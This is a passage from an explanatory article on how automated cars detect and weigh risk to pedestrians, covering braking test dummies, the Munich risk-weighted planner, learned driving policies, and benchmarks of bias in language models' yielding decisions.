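Track results for children are much scarcer. AutoVision News' *NHTSA Finalizes AEB Ruling With New Requirements for Speed & Nighttime Detection* reports that a 2024 AAA study of automatic braking for reversing cars found the systems needed improvement, especially when a child was behind the car. In May 2026 NHTSA proposed adding this type of braking to the technologies it recommends to car buyers. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* describes tests at 4 and 8 km/h with an adult dummy and one the size of a two-year-old.

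eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the US rule, sets the test conditions for cars moving forwards. A dummy representing a child of six or seven walks out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h, always in daylight. The parked cars may be as close as 2.2 metres to the centre line of the test car's path, a distance the dummy covers in about 1.6 seconds. The top speed for this test is 50 km/h, at which a car travels 22 metres in that time. The car in the first section needed about 21 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have to react almost as soon as the child appeared. If a real child ran out at 10 km/h, the car would have only 11 metres and would still be doing about 42 km/h when it hit the child.

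Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, includes a similar test in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The test takes place by day and at night, at speeds up to 60 km/h. The protocol describes the child as running, although the dummy's standard speed is also 5 km/h.

These tests can't show whether cars brake less reliably for children than for adults. In both protocols the child dummy comes out from behind parked cars, while the adult dummy is in full view. If a car does worse with the child dummy, the reason could be its size or the shorter warning. Running the same test with both dummies in the same place would separate these effects and show whether the age gap in image benchmarks also appears in braking.

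### Whom the official dummies represent

The adult dummy in the US rule represents a man of average size. Several groups asked NHTSA to add a dummy of a small woman, and the agency replied that it knew of no technical standard for one. Others asked for dummies of people using wheelchairs, walkers, motorised scooters or canes. The agency said these needed more development and research, and that it might add them later. Euro NCAP has dummies for an adult, a child, a cyclist and a motorcyclist, but none for a wheelchair user.

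The US rule allows the dummy's skin to be any colour within a range from very light to very dark, but testers don't have to repeat a run with a different colour. The dummy wears a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes, which leave little besides its face and hands showing. Luminar, a company that makes lidar sensors, objected to the standard clothing. NHTSA answered that it did not know enough to specify anything else, and that nobody had supplied data showing that current systems miss people with some skin tones.

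Neither the US nor the Euro NCAP protocol has a dummy that stoops or shuffles like a frail older person. The US dummy crosses at 5 or 8 km/h. Euro NCAP gives manufacturers a little extra credit if their cars perform as well when a crossing pedestrian moves 2 km/h more slowly than in the standard test. The walking adult dummy then crosses at 3 km/h, a plausible pace for an older person, but its posture and stride stay the same.

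Manufacturers can also earn credit for cars that cope with differences in pedestrians' appearance, such as colour, shape or accessories. They support the claim with data from real driving, and Euro NCAP does not check it on a track. Under the scoring formula, appearance is worth about 0.11 of the 10 points available for pedestrian tests, so ignoring it would barely lower a car's score.

### How the dummy shapes the design

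Ratings influence what manufacturers build. In 2019 IIHS made a good pedestrian-braking score a condition of its top safety awards. At the time, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered pedestrian braking, and one in five earned the highest score. Among 2021 models, nearly nine in ten offered it, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the highest score.

This gives engineers a strong reason to make the car stop for the test dummy and a weaker one to improve detection of anyone who looks different, so those working to a deadline would probably concentrate on the dummy. Engineers also have to avoid false alarms. Under the US rule, a car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when it passes between two parked cars. Making the software more sensitive to unusual shapes could cause more false braking without helping the car pass any more tests, because no official test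 includes a person in a wheelchair.

Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies "may encourage narrow design", and recommend varying the dummies' clothes. But IIHS told the regulator that there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy. The two views are compatible. The Honda had earned IIHS's second-highest night rating before it failed to slow for reflective strips. That is consistent with narrow design, but doesn't prove that testing with standard dummies caused the failure. The Subaru had the highest rating and stopped for almost everything, so a car built for the standard tests can also cope with other clothes.

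The regulator's demand for more research before it adds new dummies is reasonable, since a badly designed wheelchair dummy could reflect radar quite differently from a real person in a wheelchair. But manufacturers have little reason to do that research while the test leaves out wheelchair users. A research institute could resolve this by running an unofficial trial, as IIHS did with clothing.

### Why the results don't carry over to driverless taxis

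Driverless taxis carry different sensors, often including lidar, and the 2022 IIHS tests show that the choice of sensor can matter in the dark. A Volkswagen with only radar did about as well in the dark as by day, although it was the worst of the eight cars in daylight. But two cars with only cameras did about as well at night as three that combined cameras with radar, so the type of sensor alone does not predict the result.

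Emergency braking is a last resort for a driver who should already have reacted, whereas a driverless taxi can slow down when it first detects someone near the kerb. It might avoid many collisions that the cars in these tests did not. But a driverless taxi has no human driver to notice a road worker's reflective strips, so its operator has even more reason than a car maker to repeat the clothing test.

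## Simulated planners that weigh each person's risk

Once a self-driving car has detected the people around it, its planner must choose a path and can explicitly weigh their risks against each other. Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich designed their 2022 planner to do this. The published results come from simulation, but the formulas are public, so anyone can work out whom the planner protects and why. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds further tests and corrects one of the formulas.

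### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

Ten times a second, the planner generates possible paths for the next two seconds by combining different sideways movements with different speeds. It then estimates the risk each path poses to every road user.

The collision probability at each tenth of a second along the path is the share of a road user's predicted spread of positions that falls inside the space the car would occupy. Suppose a cyclist's predicted sideways position has a standard deviation of half a metre. If the car leaves a gap of 1 metre, the chance that the cyclist moves far enough sideways to touch it is about 2.3 per cent. With a gap of 1.5 metres, it is about 0.13 per cent, 17 times lower. The result is also very sensitive to the spread. If the true standard deviation were 0.6 metres, the chance of contact at 1.5 metres would be more than four times the calculated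 figure.

The planner's harm curves, which start from the change of speed $\Delta v$, have this form:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the vehicle is struck, and the other constants come from the American crash data. $H$ is the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on a six-level medical scale. It rises slowly at low speeds, then steeply, and levels off near 1.

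In the crash data, a blow to the driver's side of a car looked worse than one to the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner using those figures would have tended to steer toward the passenger's side when forced to hit another car. Geisslinger and colleagues removed this bias by treating both sides alike.

For each road user, the planner then takes the highest product of probability and harm at any moment $t$ along the path:

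$$R = \max_t \; p(t) \times H(t)$$

The planner does not add up the risk from each moment, because a cyclist close to the car now will probably still be close a tenth of a second later, and adding would count nearly the same danger many times.

These risks account only for uncertainty about where people will go, not about whether the detector has found them. The spread of predicted positions can also extend into places a vehicle cannot reach, such as beyond the edge of the road. Geisslinger points out that this leaves too little probability on the road itself, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision.

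### A ceiling on acceptable risk

Before it scores the paths, the planner sorts them into four levels: those the car cannot physically drive, those that lead to a predicted collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It picks from the best level that contains any paths. The score for valid paths combines risk with comfort and progress. If there are no valid paths, the score includes only risk.

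In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car is stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a ceiling on risk, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the added risk. With a ceiling of one ten-millionth, it stays behind the scooter. The speed penalty therefore also affects how risk is shared, because the planner accepts more danger for everyone the further the car falls below its target speed. The ceiling works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. When Geisslinger shortened the look-ahead time from two seconds to one, the planner could no longer assess the risk of overtaking properly.

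Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the ceiling on risk in their 2022 paper. They want society to decide how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility.

### The terms of the risk score

The risk part of the score has four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The first three stand for principles from the earlier arguments. $J_B$ is the average risk of all $n$ road users, $J_E$ is the average difference between their risks, and $J_M$ is the maximin term, based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer:

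$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

The worst harm does not account for probability, so it is usually far larger than the risks in the other terms. The exponent $\gamma$ reduces it, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. For example, a harm of 0.8 becomes 0.107 with an exponent of 10.

Geisslinger's equality term compares the risks to the people involved in each possible collision, rather than each person's total risk, because the car has incomplete information about the others. It can calculate its own risk from every vehicle nearby, but it calculates the other vehicles' risks only from itself, so its own total would nearly always look too high. But if a passenger faces the same small risk from each of ten cars, and each of those drivers faces that risk from the passenger's car, the equality term is zero even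 though the passenger bears about ten times as much risk from these encounters as any one driver.

The responsibility term, $J_R$, reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger:

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

The planner calculates the area that each road user could physically reach while obeying traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist would have to break a rule to get there, so $r$ rises above zero. Drivers of motor vehicles also start with a small $r$ that depends on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles make the road more dangerous. Geisslinger leaves the exact values open. He also notes that the planner could assign responsibility to the wrong person, such as a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the automated car's sensors cannot detect.

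The 2022 version of this term has a flaw. Geisslinger and colleagues write that the car will never try to increase an offender's risk without any benefit, but their formula divides $J_B$ by the number of road users and leaves the responsibility term, $J_R$, undivided. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of one half in $J_B$. If the cyclist's $r$ is 0.6, $J_R$ subtracts more than that half, so the two terms together would give a path a better score for putting the cyclist in more danger. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns that a negative term could have this effect, and he divides $J_R$ by the number of road users, so an offender's risk always keeps some positive weight.

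### Scoring the four paths

The planner can be applied to the invented example of a car passing a cyclist. On path A the car stays in the middle of its lane, on B it moves nearer the lorry, on C it brakes hard, and on D it moves nearer the cyclist. This simplified calculation treats the passenger and the cyclist as the only road users, gives each of the three principles a weight of 1, and leaves out responsibility, comfort, progress and the ceiling.

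| Path | Average risk | Difference | Maximin term, exponent 10 | Score | Maximin term, exponent 25 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 0.1074 | 0.1184 | 0.0038 | 0.0148 |
| B | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.1074 | 0.1134 | 0.0038 | **0.0098** |
| C | 0.0070 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | **0.0120** | 0.0000 | 0.0110 |
| D | 0.0065 | 0.0110 | 0.1074 | 0.1249 | 0.0038 | 0.0213 |

With an exponent of 10, the maximin term far outweighs the others and the car takes path C. With an exponent of 25, it takes path B, and the switch comes at about 23.7. This technical constant therefore determines how the passenger and the cyclist share the risk. Moving from C to B cuts the passenger's risk from 0.0090 to 0.0060 and raises the cyclist's from 0.0050 to 0.0060.

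The 2022 paper requires only that the exponent be at least 1. Geisslinger chose its value by experiment, to bring the average maximin term into roughly the same range as the others. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it is unrelated to how much priority the worst-off person deserves. The exponent also balances the terms only on average. In his simulations, the car's own average risk was about 0.00003, and even with an exponent of 25, a possible harm of 0.8 would still count about a hundred times as much as that.

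A ceiling on each person's risk could determine which path is chosen. If no one may bear a risk above 0.0085, paths C and D are ruled out, and B beats A whatever the exponent.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some reproduce recorded traffic from the United States, Europe and China, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The team compared an "ethical" planner, which had equal weights and no responsibility term, against a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

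Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison covers the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's highest risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner clearly lowered the highest risks to other people, especially vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision does them more harm.

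For his dissertation, Geisslinger reran the scenarios with weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. He also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions, where 1 is the worst harm to one road user. The figures for other vehicles are his total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

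| Planner | The car itself | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Compared with the standard planner, the selfish planner cut total harm by nearly half and even cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also avoids hitting other people.

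Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 0.33 but changed who was harmed. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated car, whose harm rose by 0.51. But harm in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much. If that result holds up, protecting cyclists this way adds more harm to people in other vehicles than to the ethical car's passengers.

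Vulnerable road users suffered more harm under maximin alone than under the selfish planner, even though maximin is meant to protect whoever could be worst off. This is probably because it ignores probability, so the car will accept a much higher chance of a collision to make the worst possible one slightly milder. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was a third higher than under the ethical planner.

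These differences come from few collisions. Since no collision can count for more than 1 per person, the 1.50 for vulnerable road users could come from as few as two severe collisions. Another set of scenarios might change the order of planners with similar totals. The large gap between the standard and selfish planners is much more reliable evidence than the 0.33 gap between the selfish and ethical planners.

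Adding a ceiling of 0.00001 to the ethical planner reduced the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the reduction from replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. The ceiling hardly changed how the harm was divided between the groups. A regulator might therefore prevent more injuries by setting a ceiling than by adjusting the weights, though the weights would still matter to cyclists.

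### Traffic that never reacts

When Geisslinger tightened the ceiling further, to 0.000001, total harm rose again to 12.73. A more cautious car can cause more harm in these scenarios because the other road users follow a fixed script. If the car slows down, the vehicle behind does not brake and may run into it. A real driver would usually react, so the test is biased against cautious driving, including hard braking like that on path C.

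The scripting of other road users also explains why the tests leave out responsibility. A scripted cyclist never tries to avoid a collision, so the automated car always has to avoid it, regardless of who broke the rules. The tests also could not show whether the responsibility term discourages people from stepping out in front of the car, because scripted pedestrians never learn.

The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad, the winning planners solved 36 per cent of the scenarios in one phase and 50 per cent in the other. The harm figures can help compare planners, but they do not predict how many people a fleet would injure.

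In a single scenario, the selfish and ethical planners usually chose such similar paths that Geisslinger could hardly tell them apart. The difference appeared only when he added up the results of many scenarios.

### Whether the principles fit together

Within months, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a criticism of the Munich planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* objects that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

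The planner may be using maximin out of context. Rawls used it to judge the basic rules of a society, which shape people's whole lives. The planner applies it to the next two seconds of driving, where the person who is worst off may change from one moment to the next. An argument for Rawls's use of maximin therefore does not automatically support the planner's.

The principles do conflict. Geisslinger compared where the car would be after two seconds under each principle. The positions were usually close, but in some scenarios they were more than 10 metres apart on average. He treats such conflicts as a reason to combine principles. The Munich team does not seem to have published a direct reply to the criticism, but this argument is probably the best reply available.

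A weighted sum answers only part of the objection. It always produces a choice when principles conflict, but that choice depends on the weights and the exponent. An engineer can have good arguments for both equality and maximin and still not know how much of one to give up for the other. The Munich planner usefully makes the weights and exponent visible, and Geisslinger presents it as a first suggestion.

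### Risk from the other road user's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from what the automated car knows, and so would overlook the problem in their blind-spot example. Their own planner therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision, one based on the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one based on that person's uncertainty about the car.

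The Munich planner's harm formula distinguishes a cyclist from a car and a light vehicle from a heavy one, so the criticism that the planner accounts for none of the differences between the two sides seems too strong. The criticism about uncertainty is right, though.

Their planner can minimise the car's own risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two. They call these the egoistic, altruistic and collective perspectives. If the risks to both sides in the four-path example stayed the same, the egoistic version would take path D, the altruistic version C and the collective version A. If the cyclist had not noticed the car, and this made the cyclist's risk two and a half times as high on every path, the collective version would take B instead.

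The researchers ran the planner on 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. Few models exist of how other people predict an automated car's movements, so the researchers set the others' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. In one merging scenario, low uncertainty led the car to speed up and take a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. With moderate or high uncertainty, it slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle, where there was more room.

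Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost (the weighted sum of risks along the planned path) by 7.45 to 8.71 per cent and lowered every other road user's by 8.4 to 22.28 per cent, depending on the uncertainty. It had little effect on how far the car travelled. At T-junctions, the car covered about 52 metres on average under both the collective and egoistic versions. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

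The lower risk to other people is partly expected, because the planner includes that risk in its score. The more useful finding is how little the car's own risk rose in return. These results are changes in calculated risk, and Tolksdorf and colleagues do not report how many people would have been hurt.

The two projects are not fully independent, because both used CommonRoad's scripted traffic, and Tolksdorf and colleagues also used the Munich team's prediction network. They found that the network often predicted physically impossible movements, with too much confidence in the first moments, and they switched to a simpler model when this happened. This finding casts some doubt on the Munich results, because an overconfident prediction can make a close pass look much safer than it is.

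### Ranked rules instead of weights

A planner could avoid weights by ranking its goals, a method called lexicographic ordering. It compares all paths on the most important goal first and uses the next one only to break ties. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a planner of this kind that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Their own planner is also partly ranked, because it won't break the risk ceiling to gain comfort or speed while a valid path exists.

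In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a more flexible version called a rulebook. Each rule measures how badly a path violates it, so crossing a line by 10 centimetres is a smaller violation than crossing it by a metre. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority but can leave some pairs unranked. For example, a regulator could rank avoiding injury above staying in lane and let each company decide how to rank comfort against speed. The company could add its own priorities without reversing the regulator's.

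In the four-path example, suppose the top rule is to keep the cyclist's risk at or below 0.0070 and the next is to minimise the passenger's risk. Paths B and C satisfy the top rule, and the car takes B because the passenger is safer on it. If the limit were 0.0085, path A would also qualify and the car would take it instead. This method uses no weights, so the choice of limit determines how the risk is divided between the cyclist and the passenger.

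If the limit were replaced with a rule to minimize the cyclist's risk, the car would take path C. It would do so even if the passenger's risk on that path were ten times as high, because even a tiny gain under a higher rule outweighs any loss under a lower one. Goodall found this weakness in a strict ranking of pedestrians above vehicles. Limits avoid it better than goals do, because once a path meets the limit, reducing the risk further doesn't improve its ranking under that rule.

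Ranked rules are easier to explain to the public than a weight of 0.35. They suit things people think a car should never trade away, while weights suit trades that almost everyone accepts, such as a little more risk for a much faster journey. The Munich design, which first sets a ceiling on risk and then uses a weighted score below it, seems a reasonable compromise, provided somebody can justify the numbers in both parts.

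### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger took his weights from an online survey. After he removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. Most were German, most were men, and the largest age group was people in their twenties. Each participant answered nine questions by choosing between two options that exposed two people to different probabilities and amounts of harm. Choosing an option implies that it has the lower score under the participant's weights, so each answer rules out some combinations of weights.

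The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent of random sets of answers. This is good evidence that the principles capture much of how these people think about risk. But they disagreed widely about the weights, with those for maximin spanning about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average of these weights is a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

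The survey's weights also do not carry over directly to the planner unless the planner uses the same exponent. The survey counted the worst harm at face value, which amounts to an exponent of 1. In one question, the worst harm was 0.6 under one option and 1.0 under the other, a difference of 0.4. With an exponent of 10, the difference would be 0.99, so a maximin weight of 0.35 would have a different effect.

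The weights can also change which path the planner chooses. In the four-path example with an exponent of 25, it chooses path B with equal weights and path C with the survey weights.

Regulators could set the numbers, or at least limits on them. Kirchmair and Paulo favour public control, and Hölzer quotes their view that "we the people have to decide". In practice much of the choice falls to manufacturers. In work presented at SAFER's seminar *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair argue that European rules are too vague to guide software, so companies have to translate them into numbers themselves. A company that does this has a commercial reason to favour its passengers.

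In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how their car behaves in an unavoidable crash, from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Such a control would be technically simple. In the Munich team's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, a single setting switches the planner between its ethical, selfish and standard versions.

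Geisslinger and colleagues want to let passengers choose the parameters, but they also want the parameters to come from a consensus among all road users. Both are possible only if the consensus sets limits within which passengers may choose, such as a maximum risk to a cyclist.

No car on sale is known to have an "egoistic" setting. The nearest equivalent is a choice of driving style. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human driver must supervise, has offered profiles that differ in following distance and in how often the car changes lanes. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes. A shorter following distance also raises the risk for the people in the car ahead, who have no say in the setting, though Tesla presents the profiles as a matter of style.

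One such setting, an earlier profile called Assertive, allowed cars to roll through some junctions where every driver has to stop. In early 2022, after discussions with the American regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable the feature. The cars rolled through at up to 9 km/h, and only if the software detected no pedestrians or cyclists nearby, so this condition did not protect anyone the software failed to detect.

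## Learned drivers and what their training passes on

The Munich planner's code lists its weights, so an engineer can look them up and change them, but a learned driver has no such list. It is a neural network that turns camera images, or a list of nearby road users, into a path for the car. Its makers adjust a very large number of internal values until it drives the way they want. Engineers call the trained network a policy. The distance it leaves when passing a cyclist, whether 90 centimetres or 1.5 metres, depends on all those values together, so nobody can find that distance by reading the code.

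A policy that learns by imitation copies recorded human drivers, including their choices about whom to stop for. With reinforcement learning, the policy practises in a simulator where it gains and loses points, and the points determine how much one person's safety is worth against another's. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives 25 points for reaching the destination and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Because hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road lose the same number of points, a policy that maximised these points would choose a 50 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian over a 60 per cent chance of leaving the road. The paper adds a separate limit on risk, partly because points like these are not enough. A policy can also learn from people's ratings of different paths, and it then depends on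 what the raters noticed and cared about.

### Whom human drivers stop for

A system that learns to drive by imitating people can also learn their biases. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) reports a test of drivers at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three White men in their twenties, all in the same clothes, took turns to step up to the kerb, face the traffic and wait for a car to stop. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited 32 per cent longer on average than the White men (9.79 seconds against 7.40), and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped (2.02 against 0.98).

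The first car stopped for 49 per cent of the Black men and 56 per cent of the White men, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap came from the cars behind, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that those drivers may have copied the car in front. Oregon law did not require drivers to stop until the pedestrian had stepped into the road, so the experiment mainly measured courtesy.

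The same team ran a larger experiment at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crossing there. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) reports that hardly any drivers stopped at the unmarked junction, whoever was waiting. Once the crossing was marked, the first car stopped for 59 per cent of White pedestrians and 49 per cent of Black pedestrians. But the average wait was about 8 to 9 seconds for every group, so the earlier 32 per cent gap in waiting time did not reappear. The clearest difference was in where cars stopped. They passed the line meant to keep them back from the crossing 71 per cent of the time for Black men and 48 per cent for White men.

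*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) found that more cars drove through a crossing in a high-income area of Las Vegas while a Black woman was in the road than while a White woman was. All three experiments found differences in the same direction, but they used few pedestrians (one of each race in Las Vegas), so some of the differences could be due to the individuals rather than their race. The evidence for a bias among American drivers is reasonably good, but the figure of 32 per cent is much less certain because it comes from six men at one crossing.

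A policy can end up more biased than the drivers it copies. In a common form of imitation training, the network gives a probability to each possible action, and training minimises

$$L = -\sum \log p(\text{what the human driver did})$$

The total is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often drivers took each action. Suppose the training data came entirely from first cars at the marked Portland crossing, and only the pedestrian's race varied. The network would learn to stop with a probability of 0.59 for White pedestrians and 0.49 for Black pedestrians. If the car then always took the more likely action, it would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian. If the two probabilities were 0.69 and 0.59, the same car would stop for everybody and the bias would disappear. Real scenes vary in far more than race, so neither extreme is likely, but turning probabilities into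 decisions can greatly enlarge a bias or hide it.

### FairYield's text test

Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, because these models have learned about unusual situations that driving data rarely covers. The models may also have learned prejudices, so Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to test for them (*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, 2026).

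The researchers began with 23,812 street images that each had one labelled pedestrian. For the text test, they picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that already implied the car should stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then added a trait, such as "wheelchair user", "Muslim" or "wealthy", and kept every other word the same. They also set the models to always give the same answer to the same text, so any change in the decision had to come from the added words.

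| Model | Median stop rate | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for women, 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for other disability labels |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower with no gender given; also lower for some disability and age groups |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Mostly not significant; about half a point between some religions |

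All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed. This result is hard to interpret, because it makes little sense for a paralysed person to set off across the road, and a model might treat the person as unlikely to step out. Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest stopping rates for "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", and this explanation doesn't work for them because neither stops anyone from walking. It also did worse for some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age than for either trait alone.

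The small differences warrant more caution, because half a percentage point is about 16 of the 3,157 scenarios. Yoldas and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped significantly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, but with dozens of labels to compare, some differences will be statistically significant by chance.

The stop rates also depend on how the researchers turned probabilities into decisions. They took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, so the rate is the share of scenes in which "stop" was the more likely answer. Qwen-3 may have given the two answers similar probabilities in many scenes, so that a modest shift changed the decision, while GPT-4o may have favored one answer so strongly that a similar shift changed nothing. A test with more ambiguous scenes could reveal a bias in GPT-4o that this one missed.

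### FairYield's image test

The image test compares each model's decisions with its own guesses about the pedestrian, because researchers cannot easily photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's skin tone changed. The researchers first asked the model whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car would have to stop for the person to cross safely. They kept the images for which the model answered yes to both. They then asked it, in separate questions, whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's most likely gender, religion, skin tone and other traits were.

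| Model | Median stop rate | Differences between guessed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black and Southeast Asian pedestrians, 10% for White, Hispanic and East Asian |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for the lightest skin tone, 0% for the darkest |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

The low medians are more alarming than the gaps. These models had just answered that the car needed to stop, but in about 99 per cent of cases LLaVA-NeXT then answered that it should not. A car that did this would be unfit to drive near any pedestrian. The models also differed in which group they favoured. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped more often for people with light skin, which resembles the results of the American field experiments, but SPHINX stopped twice as often for Black pedestrians as for White ones.

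A model's guess about someone's skin tone may partly depend on the lighting. If the model tends to label people in dark images as dark-skinned and also tends to keep driving in those images, the test will show a skin-tone gap even if skin tone has no effect on the decision. Yoldas and colleagues accept that this test is less robust than the text test and that the scene can influence it. They also couldn't run it on GPT-4o, because the model refused to guess people's traits. That refusal may protect privacy, but it makes this kind of bias harder to measure.

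Apart from GPT-4o, the models had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters (internal values). Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly because large ones are hard to run on a car's own computer. Newer models are much more capable, but someone would have to repeat the tests to learn whether they are fairer. The image test used single still images, and neither test involved a vehicle, which might have a separate braking system that overrides the model. The results are a good reason to test any language model before it controls a car, but they don't show that an existing fleet yields to people unequally.

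### Language models on the Moral Machine

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. For dividing risk, the most relevant of its nine factors is whether a model would save the passengers or the pedestrians. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on thousands of dilemmas each. A positive score below means that the model favoured pedestrians, and a negative one that it favoured passengers:

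| Who chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Human visitors to the Moral Machine | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | +0.7 |

A score of 0.7 in either direction means the model spares the favoured side about 85 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash therefore went from usually saving the passengers to usually saving the pedestrians in a single update. A company that relied on such a model could reverse its policy on whom to protect by installing the new version, and might not notice.

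The models also tended to exaggerate human preferences. Most people prefer to save the larger group but make some exceptions, and their preference scored about 0.6. GPT-4's scored above 0.9, which is close to a fixed rule.

Larger models come closer to the human average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations, 95 per cent of them from 2024 and 2025. He treated the nine preferences as coordinates and measured the distance $D$ between each model and the human average. With model size $S$, the trend was

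$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones. That helps less in a car, which travels 14 metres in each second of reasoning at 50 km/h.

A model can be closer to the average without being better. A model would score worse on this measure if it didn't share the visitors' preferences for fit people and people of high status, or if it followed the German ethics commission and ignored age. Takemoto describes the human average as a record of preferences, mainly those of Western participants, rather than a universal standard.

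Newer models agree on easy cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all judged it permissible to divert a trolley from five workers towards one. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and other recent models were also more decided than an older model, mostly giving an action a probability near 0 or 1 rather than something in between. It also found that most models leaned towards following rules.

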